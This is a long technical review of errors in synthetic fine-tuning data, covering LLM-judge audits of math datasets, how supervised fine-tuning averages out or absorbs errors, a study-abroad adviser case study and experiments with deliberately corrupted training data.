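A judge can get the overall error rate roughly right while getting many single verdicts wrong. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators reviewed 600 proofs that a language model had checked eight times each. The model accepted a proof only if it found no error in any of the eight checks. The annotators rejected 8.7% of the proofs it accepted (interval 6.3% to 11.5%) and accepted 18.1% of those it rejected (15.3% to 21.1%). These mistakes partly cancel out, so the overall rejection rates were similar, at 57.7% for the model and an estimated 52.1% for the annotators, although they disagreed on about 14%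 of all the proofs.

The instructions given to the judge also affect how many errors it flags. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long real conversations, used an independent model to audit all 1,533 items. The first instructions described part of the data incorrectly, and fixing them removed more than 600 serious flags. People then read a sample of the flagged items and confirmed a defect in half to three quarters of them, depending on the group.

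This audit also graded the written reasons separately from the reference replies. Nearly a fifth of the reasons were wrong, compared with 7 of the 1,533 replies.

### Mathematics and reasoning datasets

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared three datasets by having two language models, Fable-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol, each judge 1,000 solutions from them. Two of the datasets, Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 and DASD, are existing training sets. The third, also called ResearchMath-14K, is the paper's own collection of research-level problems.

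| Dataset | Judged incorrect by Fable-5.1 | Judged incorrect by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| DASD | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| ResearchMath-14K | 65.5% | 84.2% |

The judges rank the datasets in the same order but give different error rates. For the Nemotron set, the interval for the error rate is about 0.8% to 2.2% with Fable-5.1 and 4.4% to 7.3% with GPT-5.6-Sol. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, so at least one judge must be too lenient or too strict, and we can't tell which without human labels.

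The high error rate for ResearchMath-14K comes mostly from the solutions. Four doctoral students in mathematics reviewed some of its problem statements and gave 93.5% of those statements the top mark for assumptions and well-posedness. In 3.6% of their reviews, they reported a specific defect that could mislead a reader.

Other audits cover a dataset's problems and stored answers but not the solutions on which a student model would train. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used Qwen3-235B to examine 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning. The model removed 4,471 (11.7%). It removed only 154 (0.40%) mainly because the stored answer was wrong or a solution was missing. It removed others for faults such as a missing figure, an ambiguous question or an answer in a form that a program could not check. The dataset's error rate could therefore be reported as 0.40%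 or 11.7%, depending on which faults count as errors.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes an audit that also checked the worked solutions. GPT-5.6-Sol examined 5,440 samples from the mathematics part of OpenThoughts and rejected those with a badly posed problem, a wrong answer or a seriously flawed solution. After the audit and the removal of duplicates, 3,322 samples remained. The paper reports only the combined loss of 39%, so the share with errors could be anywhere below that.

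Nobody seems to have published an audit of the solutions in MetaMathQA, NuminaMath or OpenR1-Math, although developers use all three widely. OpenR1-Math does include verdicts on its solutions. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) used them to build a training set of 77,629 solutions that both a Llama model and a program for comparing answers had marked as correct. The verdicts don't show how many of the solutions that passed contain errors.

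The expert work involved in checking is a likely reason for the gap. Experts in the *CoachLM* project spent 129 working days on 6,000 Alpaca samples, whose responses are typically a few dozen words long. Solutions in OpenThoughts are many times longer, and checking them also requires mathematical training.

### How the choice of samples changes the rate

Some datasets contain many errors by design. Fewer than 30% of the raw questions that Shen and colleagues generated were faulty, so they aimed for three faulty questions to every sound one when they chose which to have labelled. The share of faulty questions in their test set is therefore a poor guide to the share among model-written questions in general, and the same caution applies to the 30.5% of wrong answers in MathDebugger.

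Filtering lowers the error rate. For *TEMPER* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 reworded easy problems in an emotional tone, and a filter removed rewordings that strayed from the original. An audit then flagged 17 of 2,400 rewordings for changing the mathematics, and hand inspection confirmed 13, or about 0.5% of the 2,400. One had changed an eighth to a half, and another had changed "7 more than" to "twice plus 7". Self-Instruct had no correctness check, so its error rate is roughly what a generator produces without one.

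A developer can also select errors by accident. *RREDCoT* (2026) examined open-rs, a collection of 7,000 mathematics problems from other datasets. Some questions looked trivial but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution, and almost all of these had a wrong stored answer. If a developer rates difficulty by how often a model reaches the stored answer, an easy question with a wrong answer looks hard, so choosing the hardest questions raises the share of errors.

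Human-written data also contains errors, at rates that vary just as much. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K test problems. The researchers checked only the problems where the answer from OpenAI's o3 differed from the stored one, so they would have missed any wrong answer that o3 also gave. In the audit that covered OpenThoughts, GPT-5.6-Sol rejected 62 of 2,304 problems (2.7%) from the hardest level of MATH. The error rate was much higher in BIRD, a dataset of questions and the database queries people wrote to answer them. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 BIRD samples (62%), and a second researcher verified each correction.

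### Stronger generators and harder questions

The 42% of outputs judged bad in Self-Instruct can't be compared directly with the 1.3% to 5.7% in the Nemotron set. The Self-Instruct audit covers general tasks before any check of correctness, while the Nemotron audit covers mathematics, and they used different judges and definitions of an error. Newer generators surely make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but these figures don't show that the problem is nearly solved. A fair test would have one panel judge old and new generators' answers to the same questions, and none of these audits did that.

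It is clearer that harder questions lead to more errors. ChatGPT generated both ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, and Iskander and colleagues judged them in the same way, but ToolBench has about twice the error rate. Its requests can need up to five calls to real tools with unclear documentation, while ToolAlpaca's need at most two calls to tools with tidier descriptions. In mathematics, the two judges that found few errors in the Nemotron set rejected most of the solutions to research-level problems. Developers who use stronger generators to write harder samples may therefore end up with as many errors as before, in solutions that fewer people can check.

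## How fine-tuning absorbs an error or averages it out

Two datasets with the same share of wrong answers can produce very different student models. If the wrong answers are scattered over many values, the correct answer may still be the most common one, and the student can learn it anyway. The student tends to learn the mistake when the wrong answers agree with each other.

### What the loss rewards

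Take one type of question, and treat each answer as a single token. Let $q(a)$ be the share of training samples that give the answer $a$, and $p(a)$ the probability that the student gives it. The average SFT loss over these samples is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a) + \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second is zero when $p(a)=q(a)$ for every answer and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives each answer, right or wrong, exactly as often as it appears in the data.

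Suppose that 60% of the samples give the correct answer and the other 40% are spread over eight wrong values, at 5% each. A student that reproduces these shares has an average loss of 1.50. A student that gave the correct answer 90% of the time and split the rest equally among the wrong values would be more useful, but its loss would be 1.82, so training would push it back towards 60%.

Now suppose that only 45% of the samples are correct and the other 55% share one misconception, such as reading "three times as many" as "three more". The results depend on how the program picks the student's output:

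| How the program picks the answer | Scattered errors, 60% correct | Shared misconception, 45% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw at temperature 1 | 60% right | 45% right |
| Random draw at temperature 0.5 | 95% right | 40% right |
| Always the most probable answer | 100% right | 0% right |

With scattered errors, the correct answer is 12 times as probable as any single wrong one. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio to 144, and always taking the most probable answer removes the errors altogether. A plain random draw keeps them all. With the shared misconception, lowering the temperature raises the error rate, and the student can end up always wrong even though nearly half of its training answers were right. This happens because the errors agree. If the same 55% were spread over eleven wrong values at 5% each, the correct answer would still be by far the most probable.

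Fine-tuning can average out errors as a majority vote does, with each training sample as a vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves this connection for an idealised student model with unlimited data. When sampled at temperature 1, such a student cannot outperform the best source of its training data, but at a low temperature it can if its most probable answers are better than those of every source.

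In one experiment, small language models were trained on records of human chess games that left out players above a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%.

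A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In the positions common enough to compare, the moves in its training data varied less than those in weaker players' data, and the researchers suspect that better players' mistakes are less random. A player rated 1000 may resemble a stronger player who sometimes blunders, while players rated 1500 share weaknesses. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that low-temperature sampling removes errors as long as they are uncorrelated.

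Natural errors from a single generator often don't meet this condition, because a model that misreads a question once tends to misread it again. Even different model families tend to get the same questions wrong.

A model fine-tuned on worked solutions writes its own one token at a time, so it may not reach the most common answer. Suppose 40% of the training solutions to a problem start with the same wrong step, while the other 60% are correct but start in three different ways, at 20% each. A model that always picks the most probable token will follow the wrong route.

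### When each question appears only once

The calculation above assumes that the student sees many answers to the same question. Some datasets contain hundreds of solutions per problem, but many contain only one. If that solution is wrong, the loss on the question is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the wrong solution. Errors can then average out only across similar questions that share a method.

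In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions. In 5% of the samples, they replaced the sum with a random number that differed from it in every digit, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After about 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit (5 in this example) for nearly all the corrupted additions. It had never seen their correct sums, but the other 95% of the samples had taught it to add.

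After about 5,000 steps, the model began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced almost all of them and still answered new additions almost perfectly. It had learned the wrong answers as exceptions without losing its method of addition. In about half of the corrupted additions, the researchers could still read the correct first digit from the activations at the third of the model's four layers. At the last layer, the memorised wrong digit had replaced it.

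Random errors can be far more common than 5% without hiding the rule completely. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In one setting, 80% of the training answers were wrong. The correct answer still made up 20% of answers, while each of the 112 wrong values made up only 0.7% on average. The trained network's output was poor because it had memorised the wrong answers. But its neurons responded to the numbers in regular waves, and keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron made the network answer new questions almost perfectly.

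The two experiments differed in the order of learning. Du and colleagues' model learned the rule before the exceptions, which matches the usual finding, summarised in *Shape of Thought* (2025), that networks fit consistent patterns before noise. In Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy on the wrong answers rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. Liu and Lu trained on the whole dataset at every step, and suggest that in this setup each wrong answer can influence training more than each correct one. Stopping training early is therefore not guaranteed to protect against random errors.

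Both experiments also used networks without prior knowledge. A student pretrained on millions of pages of arithmetic already gives 20 a high probability after "5 × 4 =", and a few samples with 25 will hardly change that. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the strongest students imitated a weaker teacher's mistakes less than smaller students did. Some students even improve on questions after training on wrong solutions to them. A student has little protection where it lacks prior knowledge, as with the entry rules of a particular university, or where it makes the same mistake as the generator.

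The kind of error matters too, since mistakes that corrupt the later steps of a solution do more harm than isolated slips.

### Repeated passes through the data

Developers usually train on the same samples for several epochs, or full passes. Repetition gives the student more chances to memorise individual solutions. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), conventional fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs, meaning the student fits its training samples better while its predictions on others get worse.

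Memorising the samples does not always lower accuracy. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained for 16 epochs on either 200 or 3,200 long reasoning traces memorised them almost perfectly. Their loss on held-out traces rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting, yet their accuracy on reasoning problems kept improving. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) likewise reports gains in mathematics and programming until about the fifth epoch.

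One explanation is that the held-out loss measures how well the student predicts the exact wording of a solution, while accuracy depends only on the final answer in the student's own solution. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model predicted the reference solutions badly after 20 epochs but still answered over 70% of the test questions correctly.

A student model that has memorised its training traces almost perfectly has also memorised most of their errors. It may still solve new mathematics problems by a sound general method, but its answer to a factual question is often a claim it memorised, so if the claim was wrong, the answer is wrong too.

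### The study-abroad adviser

In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 2,676 conversations between students and an adviser to train Hosen's study-abroad adviser. Each started from a template that a program filled with random countries, degrees and sources of funding. All of them passed checks that the roles alternated correctly, no field was empty and there were no duplicates, but nobody checked whether the advice was true.

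Hosen used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,274 of the conversations for three epochs. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.6% of the total. Hosen then gave 50 held-out prompts to the fine-tuned model and to the original, or base, model.

The fine-tuned model's answers were more similar to Gemini's than the base model's were, scoring 0.161 against 0.098 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. But in a blind comparison, a Claude model preferred the base model's answers on 23 prompts and the fine-tuned model's on 9, with 18 ties. It also rated the base model's answers as more accurate, at 2.14 against 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3. A developer who measured only similarity to Gemini would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

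The judge's accuracy scores differed on 18 prompts and favoured the base model on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these cases against government, university and other official sources. The fine-tuned model had made four confident factual errors, and the base model had made none on the same prompts. Hosen then found an error of the same kind as each of the four in the training answers:

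| Topic | The fine-tuned model's error | Related error in the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public scheme, after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Medicine at Stanford | How to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine", which Stanford does not offer | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, whose degree has a different name |
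| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Invented requirements for a master's in data science at the school, which has no such programme |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names specific scholarships with no evidence that they exist | Offers Commonwealth Scholarships to Brazilians, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth |

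The match is closest for Medicare, where the student repeated a false rule with a different waiting period. It is loosest for Harvard, where the two errors have little in common except that both are invented requirements for the same school. So the student did more than recite false sentences. It seems to have learned to answer these kinds of questions with specific details, whether or not it had reliable ones.

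The templates help explain why the errors did not cancel out. A template that combines degree titles with universities at random produces many questions about programmes that do not exist, and Gemini answered them as if the programmes were real. Those errors all train the student to accept the false premise.

A single judge compared the two models. It belongs to the same family as the judge behind Hosen's estimate, based on 40 answers, that 28% to 40% of the training answers contain an error, so a bias in that family could affect both results. The four errors are more certain because Hosen checked them against official sources. But Hosen used the judge's scores to choose which answers to check, so the count of four errors against none is not an error rate, and the base model may have made errors elsewhere. The base model's advantage did not come from refusing to answer, since it declined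 or hedged on only two of the 50 prompts, compared with one for the fine-tuned model.

The experiment also used only one training run. Hosen did not test whether the fine-tuned model became less reliable on topics where the training answers were correct. The false training answers are enough to explain the four errors, but without that test Hosen cannot rule out that fine-tuning itself caused some of the harm.

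### Borrowed phrases

Fine-tuning can cause false answers even when the training responses are true. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama 2 model, trained on human-written responses, that gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English and "atom" as the shortest. The model took the first answer from a training response about Spokane, which hosts the world's largest basketball tournament, and the second from one about cryptic crosswords that contains the words "smallest" and "atom".

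To see how common this was, four experts marked false or useless phrases in the models' answers and looked for their origin in the training data. When fine-tuning had changed all the parameters, they traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to samples about similar concepts. With LoRA, they traced only 13.9% of 500. These judgments are partly subjective, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap.

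Hosen also used LoRA, so literal copying is a less likely cause of the adviser's errors than one would infer from the 87% alone. However, Hosen's learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters, was four times as high. The adviser's answers also resemble the training answers more in their false premises than in their phrases, so a search for borrowed phrases could miss the resemblance.

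Long training responses contribute to the problem. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten 1,000 long, detailed responses and trained a second model on the short versions. In about half of the pairs of answers that experts compared, only the answer from the model trained on the long responses contained made-up information. A model trained to write at length has to supply more detail, and it may not have learned enough facts to do so accurately.

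*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when models are asked questions outside their knowledge, their wrong answers resemble the responses given to unfamiliar questions in their training data. If those responses are confident and specific, the model's guesses will be too, whereas a model trained to respond "I don't know" is more likely to give that answer.

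### Training on facts the student does not know

A confident false statement by a language model is often called a hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training on true but unfamiliar facts causes hallucinations. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each of their questions 170 times, using ten prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

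The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on held-out questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data hardly affected accuracy. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and they reduced its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of its best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

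Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that learning new facts during fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

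To find out what caused the loss, they taught the model 10,000 invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The researchers used the model's activations from before this training to measure how similar each kind of name was to real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction.

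| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| The same with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| The same with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

With a million invented facts, the loss grew to 39 points for the realistic names but stayed between 0 and 4 for the random codes. The model had learned both sets completely, so a lack of storage space cannot explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues propose that similar names share parts of the model's memory. In their simplified account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

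$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each $k$ is the list of numbers that represents a name, and the angle brackets measure the overlap between the two lists.

The invented places matter for synthetic data because they resemble what a generator makes up. A false scholarship usually has a name similar to those of real scholarships. On this account, learning the false one could damage the student's knowledge of the real ones as well as teach it a false fact.

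Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of old knowledge by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The 15-point drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 samples from Alpaca, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. It protects old knowledge, but it doesn't stop the model from learning new facts that are false.

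The effect of unknown facts depends on how they are distributed across types of fact, as well as on their number. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's university and field of study. When every training fact of one type was unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and its accuracy on other types also dropped. When the training data kept some known facts of that type, accuracy declined much more gradually.

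The models had also begun to attend less to the person's name and rely more on the rest of the question, which would lead them to give a typical answer for that kind of question. Training on a few known facts near the end largely repaired this. Synthetic datasets on narrow subjects, such as visa rules, may be especially risky if almost all of their facts are new to the student.

The most recent evidence comes from open-ended answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split human-written responses into single claims and tested which ones Qwen3-4B could recall without help. They then made training sets with the same questions and number of refusals but different shares of known claims, and asked each student model for 500 short biographies.

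| Known share of the factual claims in training | Claims that were supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The student trained only on known claims was more reliable, partly because it declined to write about 43% of the people, but it also produced fewer true claims in total. The small difference between training on 50% and 0% known claims suggests that a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to cause most of the harm, although this result comes from one model and one dataset.

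Selecting claims that the student already recalls consistently would not remove every error. If the student consistently makes the same error as the generator, the selection will keep the false claim.

### When students become generators

Developers often use a fine-tuned model to write the training samples for the next one. Hosen cites Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that repeated training on generated text makes a model's output worse and less varied. The loss-based account suggests how wrong answers would develop over such generations.

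On the type of question discussed earlier, the first generator is right 45% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake. If each student learns its training data exactly and then writes the data for the next student, the table shows how often each would be right, when sampling at temperature 1, under different ways of producing the data.

| How the training data are made | First student | Second student | Third student |
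|---|---|---|---|
| No check, temperature 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| No check, temperature 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| Majority vote over many attempts | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Check that passes 98% of correct and 15% of wrong solutions, at random | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| Check that passes 98% of correct solutions and always misses the same 15% of wrong ones | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Without a check, nothing in the process favours the correct answer. A lower temperature, which developers may choose to get cleaner samples, strengthens the misconception a little more each time. A majority vote leaves only the misconception after one step. In a similar case, a small model's accuracy fell to zero when Wang and colleagues trained it on its own majority answers to competition problems.

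The results with a check come from multiplying the odds. If a check passes correct solutions with probability $r$ and wrong ones with probability $q$, then each generation changes the odds of a correct solution by

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{r}{q}\times\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}$$

If a check passes 98% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, the odds that an answer is correct improve about 6.5 times per generation. This continues only if the check misses errors at random. If it misses the same kinds of error every time, as real checks tend to do, there is no further gain after the first generation.

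Scattered errors become more dangerous over generations if the data lose their variety. In the example with 60% correct answers and eight wrong values, a vote among the first generator's attempts would find the correct answer. But suppose the developer takes only one solution per question and the student memorises it. On 40% of such questions, the student will give the same wrong answer every time. Voting among the student's attempts cannot correct this, because the first generator's random error has become systematic in the student.

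Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for only one generation on its own answers to questions that required factual knowledge. In the biographies it then wrote, 34.0% of the claims were supported, slightly fewer than the 36.0% after training on the original human responses. For another version, they checked the claims in the model's answers against Wikipedia and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers using only the claims that passed. The share of supported claims rose to 42.3%. The rewriting may have contributed to this rise, as may a step that asked for longer first drafts, without which the share was only 37.8%. Still, the model's own answers helped only after a check had brought in information from outside the model.

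## Experiments with deliberately corrupted data

Natural errors cluster on hard questions. If a student model does badly after training on data with such errors, the cause may be the errors or the difficulty of the questions. Researchers can separate the two by corrupting a chosen share of correct data, so they know exactly how many errors the training data contains and of what kind.

### Digits changed after the calculation or during it

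In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer compared local and propagating errors. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 worked calculations and tested it on 1,000 new ones. A program wrote the training solutions using a schoolbook method and listed the intermediate values. For 5 + 6, these included the two digits, their sum of 11 and the carry of 1.

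For local errors, the program finished the calculation and then replaced digits at random. A carry of 1 might become a 7 in the text, but the next column would still use the 1. For propagating errors, the program changed numbers while the calculation was running, so the later lines used the wrong values. The questions stayed correct in both cases.

A model still learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly when a program had introduced local errors by corrupting 70% of the digits in every training solution, but it learned nothing when the program corrupted 90% of them.

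Part of the reason is that random errors are spread across many different wrong answers. Suppose the program corrupts a digit by replacing it with one of the nine others, chosen at random. If it corrupts 70% of digits, the correct digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one only about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the training text no longer shows which is correct.

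Scattering alone is not enough, because a model trained on bare answers did much worse. Its accuracy fell in proportion to the share of corrupted samples, almost regardless of how many digits in each were wrong. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that intermediate steps help in two ways. A model that sees the steps needs fewer samples to learn a method, and it can predict the next token from several earlier values, relying on the correct ones. In the beef problem, a student that sees "5 × 4 = 25 pounds, and 20 × 5.50 = 110" can learn to get the 20 from the 5 and the 4 in the question and ignore the 25.

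An error that propagates leaves fewer correct values to rely on. When the program changed more than half of the numbers during the calculation, the model failed on every task. When the task was to find the median of a list, the model became unreliable once more than about 30% of the numbers were changed.

The same percentage corrupts more of the text when errors propagate, however. If a calculation produces 30 numbers and each has a 10% chance of being changed, only about 4% of the solutions contain no error, and much of the text after the first error is wrong. Local errors at the same rate leave 90% of the digits correct. So the experiment suggests that one propagating error does more harm than one local error, but it can't show whether it does more harm per wrong token.

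Local errors also did more damage where solutions skipped steps, as solutions in ordinary language often do. The multiplication solutions gave the results of their additions without the working, and the model learned those additions poorly from corrupted data.

Havrilla and Iyer concluded that developers should prioritize removing solutions with propagating errors. They expected larger models' solutions to contain mainly local errors, but Misra and colleagues found that early errors in a small model's solutions usually carried through to the end.

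### Long traces and larger students

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar digit test with a much larger student. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces with correct answers. Training on the intact traces raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. When random digits replaced 50% of the originals, the average after training was 64.2%. It was 62.0% with 70% replaced and 2.7% with every digit replaced.

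The collapse again came when the correct digit was no longer more common in the training text than any other digit. A random digit from 0 to 9 is correct one time in ten, so at a corruption rate of 70%, 37% of the digits were still correct and each wrong digit appeared 7% of the time. At 100%, all ten digits were equally likely.

The team also changed the order and number of the reasoning steps, leaving the final written solution after the trace intact:

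| Change to the trace | 33% of steps affected | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Small differences in these averages mean little, because a single problem in AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, moves the average by 0.8 points. The large drops are clear. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters for learning and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. But their student model could already calculate, and it mainly learned from the traces to reason at length and go back over its work. Wrong digits need not interfere with that. The result is much weaker evidence about a student that has to learn the method itself from the training data.

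In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. In some training sets, they scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of every solution. In another, they replaced each solution with the solution to an unrelated problem.

| Training solutions | All problems of up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations |
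|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Solutions to other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Scrambling 30% of the sentences barely changed average accuracy on problems like those in training but nearly halved it on longer ones. A developer who tested only on easy problems would have missed the damage. Training on solutions to other problems gave worse results than training without solutions, but the models still answered most short problems correctly, presumably without using the irrelevant steps they wrote.

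Mixing good and bad solutions can be worse than using only bad ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that as researchers gave more of the samples in a planning dataset mismatched traces, accuracy first fell, then rose until students trained only on mismatched traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. Havrilla and Iyer saw a similar dip when they deleted lines from addition solutions. With three quarters of the lines missing, accuracy fell to about 60%, but with all of them missing it reached 91%.

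One explanation is that a student performs better with a consistent format, even a useless one, than with several competing formats. This matters for synthetic data because wrong solutions are usually mixed with correct ones. Still, irrelevant solutions did not work for Puduppully and colleagues' models on long problems, so a consistent format cannot replace correct steps where the student depends on them.

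### False answers with false explanations

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) corrupted training data with fluent falsehoods, which are less obviously wrong than text containing random digits. The Falsity-Controllable dataset has about 20,000 samples on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote an explanation of the right answer and a false explanation of a randomly chosen wrong one. Cho regenerated any false explanation that mentioned the right answer. In the programming tasks, the wrong answer was the solution to another task.

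Cho fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, both released in 2023, on five mixtures. The average in the table covers a broad set of benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects using four-option multiple-choice questions.

| False samples | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, MMLU | LLaMA 1, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 53.0% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
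| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% | 26.5% |

LLaMA 2's MMLU score fell 8 points as the share of false samples rose from 0% to 75%, and almost 30 more as it rose from 75% to 100%. The number of answer options helps explain the sudden fall. When a question has four options and 75% of samples are false, each option, right or wrong, is equally likely to be the training answer. The data then don't favor any option, so the student can still use what it learned earlier. At 100%, the right option is never the training answer, so the student can learn to avoid it.

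Guessing would give about 25% on MMLU. With some 14,000 questions, a score of 19.7% is too low to be bad luck. A model that had merely lost its knowledge would score near 25%, so LLaMA 2 must still have had information about which options were right. Suppose that it avoided the right option on a share $k$ of the questions and guessed on the rest. Then

$$0.25\,(1-k) = 0.197, \qquad k \approx 0.21$$

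On this simple account, the model systematically avoided the right answer on about a fifth of the questions. LLaMA 1's accuracy ended close to 25%, and a loss of knowledge would explain that equally well.

Training raised the probability of wrong options, and the student model also chose wrong options on new questions. For example, when Cho asked which planet humans live on, the model chose the Sun and explained that the Sun is the largest object in the solar system. Cho describes this behaviour as intentional lying, but the effect of training can explain the scores without assuming any intention.

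An unusual answer format can also produce a very low score. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and correct answers the same and changed only the required format, for example from a plain answer to a field in a data structure. This moved an untrained model's accuracy by up to 70 points on one benchmark. Cho's three printed examples show the corrupted model naming wrong options in readable form, which suggests that format alone doesn't explain its low score, but three examples are weak evidence.

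Cho also tested whether the damage was permanent by retraining the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the correct samples. Most scores recovered considerably but stayed below those of a model trained only on correct samples. The recovery suggests that much of the knowledge had survived, because the training set covers only a small part of what MMLU tests. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) provides similar evidence for models that process images and text. After training on corrupted data, these models were better at identifying corrupted samples than models trained on clean data.

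The remaining gap is harder to interpret because the retrained model went through two rounds of fine-tuning and the comparison model only one. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned twice on correct data, so the second round itself could account for some of the gap.

### Corrupted instruction sets

Das and colleagues corrupted more varied data. They took 10,000 samples from each of three instruction sets: Super-Natural Instructions and Dolly, which people wrote, and the cleaned version of Alpaca. They made the output wrong in half of the samples. A program turned "True" into "False", chose another option or replaced a number, and GPT-4 changed the meaning of longer texts. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 on each set.

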